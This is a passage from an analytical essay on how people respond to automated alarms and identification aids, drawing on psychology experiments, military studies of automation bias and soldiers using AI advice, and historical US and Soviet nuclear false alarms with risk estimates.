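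Several attempts to lower the volunteers' threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback lowered it, and it stayed lower during periods when targets were rare. Some misses may also be slips by people used to pressing "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search when people could correct their last answer, but in later studies it persisted in harder searches.

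The low-prevalence effect could weaken the protection a human check provides. An operator who checks all of the warship's alarms will find a threat about once in 22 checks. If the figures from the 2005 experiment applied, the operator would wrongly dismiss 16% to 30% of the real threats the machine had detected. Raising the share of alarms that are real would therefore help the crew recognise attackers as well as reduce its workload.

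### When the definition of a threat expands

Levari and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rarer among 800 computer-generated faces, people judged more of the mild ones to be threatening. With the dots, the shift persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to be consistent.

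If operators reacted this way, a long quiet period would make them more likely to see hostile intent in an ordinary flight, whereas the low-prevalence effect would make them less likely to. The tasks differ in that the definition of a tool stays the same however rarely one appears, while "threatening" has no fixed boundary. Judging hostile intent resembles both tasks, because the evidence is hard to see and the category is vague.

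In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target as targets grew rarer. Without feedback, they became more willing. An air-defence crew often gets no such feedback, so its definition of a threat might expand. In training exercises, where instructors reveal the answers, the same crew might become too reluctant to raise an alarm. Both possibilities are inferences from experiments with coloured dots and need to be tested on radar tracks.

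### Alarms that show how likely a threat is

A yes-or-no alarm looks the same whether the evidence is overwhelming or barely over the threshold. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) reports tests of graded alarms, in which an automatic monitor used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a signal or from noise. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Manzey and colleagues report that in later experiments people also made better decisions with graded alarms when they had no other source of information.

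In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Slightly reducing the aid's false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed its advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

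In air defence, a graded alarm would separate tracks into groups with very different chances of being hostile. With the earlier detector (d' of 3) and 10 attackers among 10,000 tracks, a red alarm would be right about 75% of the time if it used the strict threshold from the earlier table, which counts misses and false alarms equally. An amber alarm could cover the scores between that threshold and the lower one that counts a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and it would be right about 5% of the time. The crew could act quickly on red alarms and check the amber ones.

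But of the seven or eight attackers this detector would catch, five or six would trigger only an amber alarm. A crew that learned to treat amber as "probably nothing" would miss most of the attackers that the lower threshold was meant to catch. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* concluded that the possible benefits of such alerts needed more research.

### Alarms outside the laboratory

Evidence from studies of natural disasters is mixed on how strong the cry-wolf effect is. About three-quarters of tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. According to Nautilus, a 2019 study by Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that they were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false. It also found that people in areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

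Other studies found an effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009) linked higher regional false alarm ratios to more tornado deaths and injuries. Trainor and colleagues (2015) wrote that much earlier research suggested no cry-wolf effect, but they found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties where more warnings were false. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time. None of these studies assigned false alarms to places at random, so differences in housing, storms or local habits could explain some of the results.

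In *Crying Wolf*, a review of research on disaster warnings, Mackie (2011) complained that some authors who called the cry-wolf effect a myth also described people becoming complacent after repeated warnings. Mackie also suggests that the evidence is mixed because people who respond to a warning by looking at the sky, checking the wind or calling their neighbours may appear to be ignoring it. Manzey's students behaved similarly when they could check an alarm.

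A false alarm can also make people more afraid. In January 2018, residents of Hawaii received a mistaken alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. According to the University of California, Irvine, an analysis of more than a million tweets found that the alarm made many people anxious and that the fear could persist. In a separate survey described by Nautilus, one person said they would never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would prepare better for the next alert.

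Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner studied a real false alarm in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. On 26 October 2024, Israel's system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the country's first public earthquake alert, so residents had no earlier false alerts to make them doubt the system. The case is therefore better suited to measuring the damage from a single false alarm than the gradual loss of trust that Getty and Bliss studied.

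Outside the laboratory, people can also turn an alarm off, which most experiments don't allow. Cazares cites press reports from 1987 that someone aboard the USS Stark had switched off an audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the visual warning of the Iraqi jet appeared. That year, investigators of a fatal Amtrak train crash found a warning whistle wrapped in tape, and train crews said they sometimes muffled the whistle because it was annoying. These people may have believed the alarms but disliked the noise. An experiment that counts only responses to alarms would miss people silencing them because of the noise, and so would a forecast of crew behaviour based on the share of alarms that are real.

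### Applying the results to combat

Threats were much more common in these experiments than in air defence. In Manzey's experiments, about one container in 19 was faulty even in the group with the rarest faults, compared with one hostile track in 1,000 for the warship. The students saw six containers a minute. If one in 1,000 had been faulty, a fault would have appeared about every three hours, and showing each student 20 faults would have taken more than 55 hours. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how people respond when 10% to 90% of alarms are real, but much less about how they respond when 1% are real, or how a crew responds when it has never seen a real attack.

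The sessions were also short. Each of Manzey's blocks lasted about 13 minutes, and the students knew the alarm's record before the measured blocks began. A crew on a six-month deployment has to judge the alarm from its own experience, in which false alarms may come in bursts. Over that time, the crew could get better at recognising common false alarms, but it could also get bored.

Students who could earn a bonus of a few euros had far less at stake than a crew that might die or kill 200 passengers. It is hard to say how this would change the results. Fear of missing an attack could make a crew respond to alarms that the students ignored, and Manzey's students already tended to respond when only points were at stake. Fear of killing civilians could make a crew respond less. The students also worked alone, while an air-defence operator has colleagues who may notice an ignored alarm and superiors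 who may press for a decision.

The low-prevalence effect is better supported by studies of professionals. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport security screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to carry over to military operators than its exact size. The same is probably true of the finding that people check less when they have more work, since a crew under attack would be much busier than a student with two extra tasks.

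## Experiments with soldiers and automated identification aids

Military researchers have run similar experiments with rifles, radar images and pictures of aircraft, sometimes using soldiers as participants. Many of these experiments test for misuse (following an aid when it is wrong) and disuse (ignoring it when it is right). One cause of misuse is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without weighing other available evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

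### Searching for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 students viewed 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an aid that was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which students viewed slides for three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a soldier. After each slide, the aid showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent", and the student answered with no time limit. Students' error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability.

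Students would have made some of these mistakes without any aid. If their error rate alone would have been 20% of slides, for example, bad advice raised it by seven percentage points and good advice lowered it by seven.

Misuse can have the higher rate and still cause a minority of the errors when the aid is usually right. If the 27% and 13% rates applied to every aid, a student with the 90% aid would make about six errors on the 23 slides where the aid was wrong and 26 on the 203 where it was right. The total would be 32 or 33 errors, compared with 23 for someone who simply copied the aid. With the 60% aid, a student would make about 42 errors, far fewer than the aid's 90.

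In related experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before seeing the aid's answer. After 200 slides, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had each made. Each student then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who knew the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

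Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that seeing the aid's answer first encourages misuse, while deciding first removes that influence and leaves a tendency towards disuse. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because participants in one set of experiments answered slide by slide with advice on the screen, while those in the other chose once whose answers would earn a reward. Still, if air-defence operators must commit to a judgement before they see the machine's label, designers should expect some of them to reject correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

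### Boxes on radar images

An aid can also show people where to look. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) showed 12 observers radar images that each contained a Scud missile launcher and two support vehicles. The observers had to find the launcher in each image, once without help and once with four boxes marking possible targets.

On average, the boxes made the observers more confident but did not improve their speed, accuracy or sensitivity. Results differed greatly between good and bad cues, however. Observers did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no boxes, even though they could see the whole image and knew that it contained a launcher.

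See and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and others, in which operators correctly designated 67% of targets without automatic cues. The figure was still 67% when the cues included three false alarms per image, but it rose to 90% with one false alarm and 93% with none. If the software also marked the target in every image, the cues did not help when only one in four was correct, but helped a lot when half were.

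In another experiment they review, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked observers to rate the tactical value of 16 simulated recognition systems on infrared images. Only two scored above 50 out of 100. Both had hit rates of at least 70% and no more than one false alarm per image.

Graybeal, a psychologist who worked for the US Army, found that visual cues substantially helped soldiers search scenes, but helped less when they were imprecisely positioned.

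Most images that an operator searched for mobile launchers would contain none. But every image See's observers searched contained at least one, so the experiment cannot show how often false boxes would lead people to report a launcher that was not there.

### A detector biased towards friends or enemies

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested 28 soldiers in a virtual battlefield, by day and by night. They had to find human targets and identify them as hostile or friendly, with and without a detector that highlighted some of the targets. In different conditions, the detector was more likely to highlight hostile targets, more likely to highlight friendly ones, or equally likely to highlight either. A soldier who knew the detector's bias could treat a highlight as a hint about a target's identity,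 although the detector never labelled targets as hostile or friendly.

Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes the equipment used in this research. Screens surround the soldier, who looks down a modified rifle with a display inside its sight. Yellow boxes appear around some targets.

The detector helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night. Their sensitivity in telling friends from enemies was also higher for highlighted targets, perhaps because they found those targets sooner and had longer to look at them. The soldiers shifted their decision threshold in the direction of the detector's bias, but by less than the best strategy required. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood-ratio threshold.

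Suppose that half of all targets are hostile, both errors are equally bad and a soldier has a d' of 2. With an unbiased detector, the best threshold leads the soldier to shoot 16% of friends. If the detector instead highlights twice as large a share of enemies as of friends, the best β for highlighted targets falls to 0.5, and the soldier would shoot 26% of highlighted friends. With the opposite bias, β rises to 2 and the soldier would shoot 9%. A soldier who adjusts the threshold too little would shoot somewhere between 16% and the new figure in each case. Adjusting too little therefore leads to fewer shots at highlighted friends when the detector is biased towards enemies, and more when it is biased towards friends.

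The increase in sensitivity helps protect friends. If highlighting raised d' from 2 to 2.5, the soldier with the hostile-biased detector would shoot about 17% of highlighted friends, almost the same share as with no bias and no improvement. Better sensitivity therefore does not by itself show that an aid reduces fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces).

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers fired M16 rifles at friendly and enemy targets under different levels of visibility, with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. As expected, the number of friendly targets they shot depended on both the aid's reliability and how well they could see. The number of enemies they missed did not change significantly, and using the aid caused no practical delay. These results suggest that a dependable aid can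 prevent some fratricide without causing soldiers to miss many more enemies. But with only 12 soldiers, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest increase in missed enemies.

### When a friend-or-foe query gets no reply

Bryant and Smith explain in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2009) that some rifle aids query transponders on friendly units, much as an aircraft's IFF does. The soldier should again treat a missing reply as "unknown", because civilians and friendly units with broken transponders do not reply either.

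The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on who else is nearby. Suppose that 10% of friendly transponders fail:

| People in the area | Queries with no reply | Share of those who are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 55 | 91% |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 19 | 53% |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies, 100 civilians | 119 | 8% |

The device works equally well in all three places, but if both errors are equally bad, a soldier who gets no reply in the third place needs about 100 times as much further evidence before firing as a soldier in the first. A soldier who learned to treat "unknown" as "hostile" on a range full of enemies would be badly prepared for a town.

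Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid's "unknown" response is. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. The half who were told the response's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately when it changed. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then put the reliability on the display and found that people used this information better when it was part of the identification symbol than when it appeared separately.

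Hollands told Motherboard that, similarly, people who knew about the biased detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Jamieson concluded that an aid doesn't have to be perfect and that designers could put effort into communicating its reliability instead. That is reasonable if the aid's reliability was measured in conditions similar to those where it is used. But as the table shows, a figure measured in one place can be badly wrong in another, and a soldier who trusts the wrong figure may do worse than one who was given none.

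A second source of information could resolve some of the unknowns. Bryant and Smith compared transponder queries with blue-force tracking, which shows soldiers the positions of friendly units on a map. A friend with a broken transponder might still appear on the map, unless the same fault disabled both systems. Neither system can distinguish an enemy from a civilian.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

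*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

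Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested. In rounds with AI advice, people with very little background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

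Switching can be the right choice, however, and most of these participants had good reason to doubt themselves. They had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched less often after AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (more than 25%).

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of all three features to check the AI's answer.

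| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted share switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Wrong advice from the AI could mislead only participants whose first answer was correct. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, this advice changed a correct answer roughly 35% of the time for the public and 11% for the cadets.

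Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI could explain the difference, but they cannot establish this. The cadets were much better at the task, although the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores. They also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier AI rounds. This figure probably overstates how often people refused good advice. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which seems unlikely given that they could usually identify the aircraft themselves. The count seems to include rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed, so there was no answer to change.

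The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues consider a sign of well-calibrated trust. That was sensible given the description, but the advice was right only about half the time however the survey described it. A manufacturer's exaggerated claims could influence officers in the same way. Cadets who were right more than half the time on their own did best by ignoring the AI, but ignoring an aid that was right 95% of the time would cause many errors.

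### Whether a human check removes false alarms

A person who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell a false alarm from a real one. The warship's classifier in the earlier examples raises about 200 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. If an operator with no other evidence rejects half of these alarms at random, about 100 false alarms and five real ones remain, so the share that are real is still 4.5%. The check also delays the response and dismisses half of the attackers the classifier detected.

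A check can help a great deal if it uses independent evidence. If the operator did as well as Dzindolet's students, who wrongly accepted 27% of false alarms and wrongly rejected 13% of real ones, about 54 false alarms and eight real ones would remain, so 13% of the accepted alarms would be real. If the operator accepted only 8% of false alarms, about the rate at which cadets switched to wrong AI answers, roughly 17 false alarms would remain and a third of the accepted alarms would be real. These rates come from experiments in which about half the slides contained a soldier or half the advice was wrong, so they could be quite different on a ship where attacks are extremely rare.

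Checking the AI's advice was harder in the second five rounds of the aircraft survey, because participants had less time or a worse view, and in some cases one of the three features was completely hidden. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, but even with one feature hidden, they still had two to go on. The harder rounds also always came last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

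People who have independent evidence may still combine it poorly with a machine's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they had information about the case that the AI lacked, but did not perform better on average when they had the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own evidence, which is the mistake Amin and colleagues use their model to warn about.

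People may also check a system's output less carefully when it reports high confidence. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, even though they generally gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Fact-checkers can correct a mistake later, but a weapon system that followed this policy would fire without a human check on any airliner that its classifier misidentified as an attacker with high confidence.

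## Operating records: false alarms in nuclear missile warning

A nuclear attack is the extreme case of a rare threat. American and Soviet (later Russian) crews have watched for one around the clock since the 1960s, and every indication of an attack has turned out to be false. A missed attack could destroy a country's leaders and much of its nuclear force, while leaders who believed a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Declassified American documents give counts of the alarms and show how crews recognised the most serious ones as false. The Soviet record rests mostly on memoirs and interviews.

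### From a sensor to the president

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after false alerts in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a nearby submarine can take much less.

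The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that judged whether an attack was under way. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. All three also received data directly from the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles.

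If a signal might be a launch, duty officers at the four posts hold a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to help forces survive. The last step, a "missile attack conference", includes the president. No missile attack conference had taken place when the senators reported.

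Hart and Goldwater call the use of two physically different sensors a fundamental feature of the system. A fire can resemble a rocket engine to a satellite, and a piece of space debris can resemble a warhead on radar, but one harmless event rarely does both. If satellites gave 150 false indications a year and radars gave 10, at unrelated times, false indications from both would occur within ten minutes of each other only about once every 18 years. This protects against sensor errors but not against faults in the computers that process and transmit the data.

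The rule could also weaken in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence in an attack. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor would be enough to justify that confidence.

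### Counts of warning conferences

Hart and Goldwater published figures for 18 months:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences followed either a real physical event or a change to a sensor's position or settings. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year also led duty officers to confer. Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the officers quickly dismissed most of these launches because the missiles were flying in harmless directions.

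Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a test on 15 March 1980, and that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a missile, so this was a false alarm about intent.

William Odom was military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. On 3 October 1979, he received a call at four in the morning about a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. A radar had in fact detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Faulty data caused the other two threat assessment conferences.

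Barrett and colleagues use yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 that add up to 999 display conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. The first stage therefore screened out more than 99% of the false alarms. If a real attack came once a century and always led to both kinds of conference, about 1 in 14,000 display conferences and 1 in 87 threat assessment conferences would concern a real attack, so a general who joins a threat assessment conference should still expect a false alarm.

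These counts are incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen estimated two or three a year. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD had chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer equipment produces fewer false alarms.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

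On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

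When the warning centre contacted radar sites, they reported no attack, contradicting the screens, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Tensions with Moscow were also low, which made a surprise attack less plausible. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. Even so, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way (Air Force Historical Foundation, *November 9, 1979*), by which time the missile Odom had worried about a month earlier would have landed.

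Many accounts say a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that version a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that testers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide, in which Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Gates may have confused two incidents. His numbers do not match the 1,400 shown on the screens in November, but the alarm of 3 June 1980 did begin in the middle of the night, with a missile count that jumped.

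NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it built an off-site test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of the night of 3 June 1980 from declassified documents, which disagree on some details. The times below follow his *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

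| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
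| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers had good reasons to doubt the screens. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the screens at different posts showed different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. At one point the Pentagon's display listed 220 missiles as having already landed, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

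Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. They say the threat assessment conference was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since NORAD had already rejected the data more than once. He thinks the officers were following their checklists.

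Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in a device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD continually tested the line by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of these zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, so its staff could not see the error.

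This explanation may be incomplete. Screens had also shown 9,000 missiles for a few seconds on 28 May and 6 missiles on 6 June, and Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain those numbers. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

The 6 June alarm came while NORAD was running the system in its 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. A program installed to catch the error failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference. Strategic Air Command still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

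Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. A low threshold makes sense for a step that crews can reverse, and Hart and Goldwater called the alert prudent. But such steps still carry risk, because the other side may see them and respond. Reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and a US defence official would not rule it out. Under new instructions, the duty officer would usually compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also changed the format of its test message and added a screen showing what it was sending.

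The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that crews could recognise errors when the sensors were clear and no crisis was under way. They do not support Brown's stronger assurance to Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation.

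Brown also worried about misses, and wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, but the record contains no answer.

### September 1983: what Stanislav Petrov prevented

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet software reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. Within minutes it reported several more, for a total of five according to Physics Today, and issued a "missile attack" warning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that relations were tense, partly because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

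The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the picture from the satellite's sensors, which operators could also view, did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported a false alarm. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not begin one with so few missiles, and that the new satellite system was unreliable. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

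Under pressure, Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, even though his crew had just checked the computer that raised it. The sources give less support to the popular claim that his decision prevented a nuclear war. The alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and the command posts above him would probably have recognised it as false anyway.

Soviet procedure also made an immediate launch unlikely. Because of the country's geography, radar warning would have come too late for a launch before the first warheads arrived, so Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig writes that leaders that night would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which lets a launch order reach the missiles but does not launch them. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

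Forden sees more danger than Podvig, arguing in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Americans and Russians had each twice come close to launching because of false alarms since the late 1970s. They disagree largely about what Soviet leaders would have done with a warning they believed. Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed, but he acknowledges that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents and that a launch on warning was technically possible. His verdict that the danger in 1983 was "somewhat exaggerated" seems about right.

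Other Soviet alarms resemble the American ones. In January 1978, a radar commander in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official, and the simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real warning. Officers cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres, and the crews at all but one recognised the mistake.

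A faulty satellite is much more likely than an all-out attack to produce a report of five missiles, so, as Petrov argued, the small number favours a false alarm. But an enemy who knew that officers reasoned this way could begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions protected against false alarms without requiring anyone to guess the enemy's plan. Russia may rely on this practice less today, since its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" of a missile launch. Podvig, however, thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed.

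### From false alarms to a yearly risk

In the 1980s, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott estimated how likely it was that a serious false alarm in a crisis would remain unresolved when leaders had to decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues adapted this part of their model. If crews take y minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, leaders have w minutes to decide, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, then

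P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

*Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for the mean time needed to resolve a false alarm. During a crisis, leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack on the United States by intercontinental missiles, and 0.3% of false alarms would still be unresolved after that time. For submarine-launched missiles, they would have about 3 minutes, and 40% of false alarms would still be unresolved. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 display conferences on possible threats. The expected number left unresolved would be 0.04 if they all appeared to involve intercontinental missiles, and nearly five if they all appeared to involve submarine-launched missiles.

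Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur. Barrett and colleagues added this, along with the chance that leaders would launch, using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. In calm periods, the yearly risk is

threat assessment conferences per year × chance that one becomes a missile attack conference × chance that leaders then launch

In the model, an unresolved display conference can also lead to a launch during a crisis. The most likely crisis rate was set at one in 50 years, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. The mean estimate of the yearly risk was 2% and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch in calm periods lowered the mean to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

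The chance of a launch is the weakest input, because no leader has ever ordered one in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues use a formula that assigns an average probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has not happened in n opportunities. They count one opportunity in calm conditions, in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase. That gives a one-in-three chance of launch. They count no opportunities during a crisis, which gives a one-in-two chance. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases in 1995. If he is right, removing that incident from the count raises the estimate for calm conditions to one in two as well.

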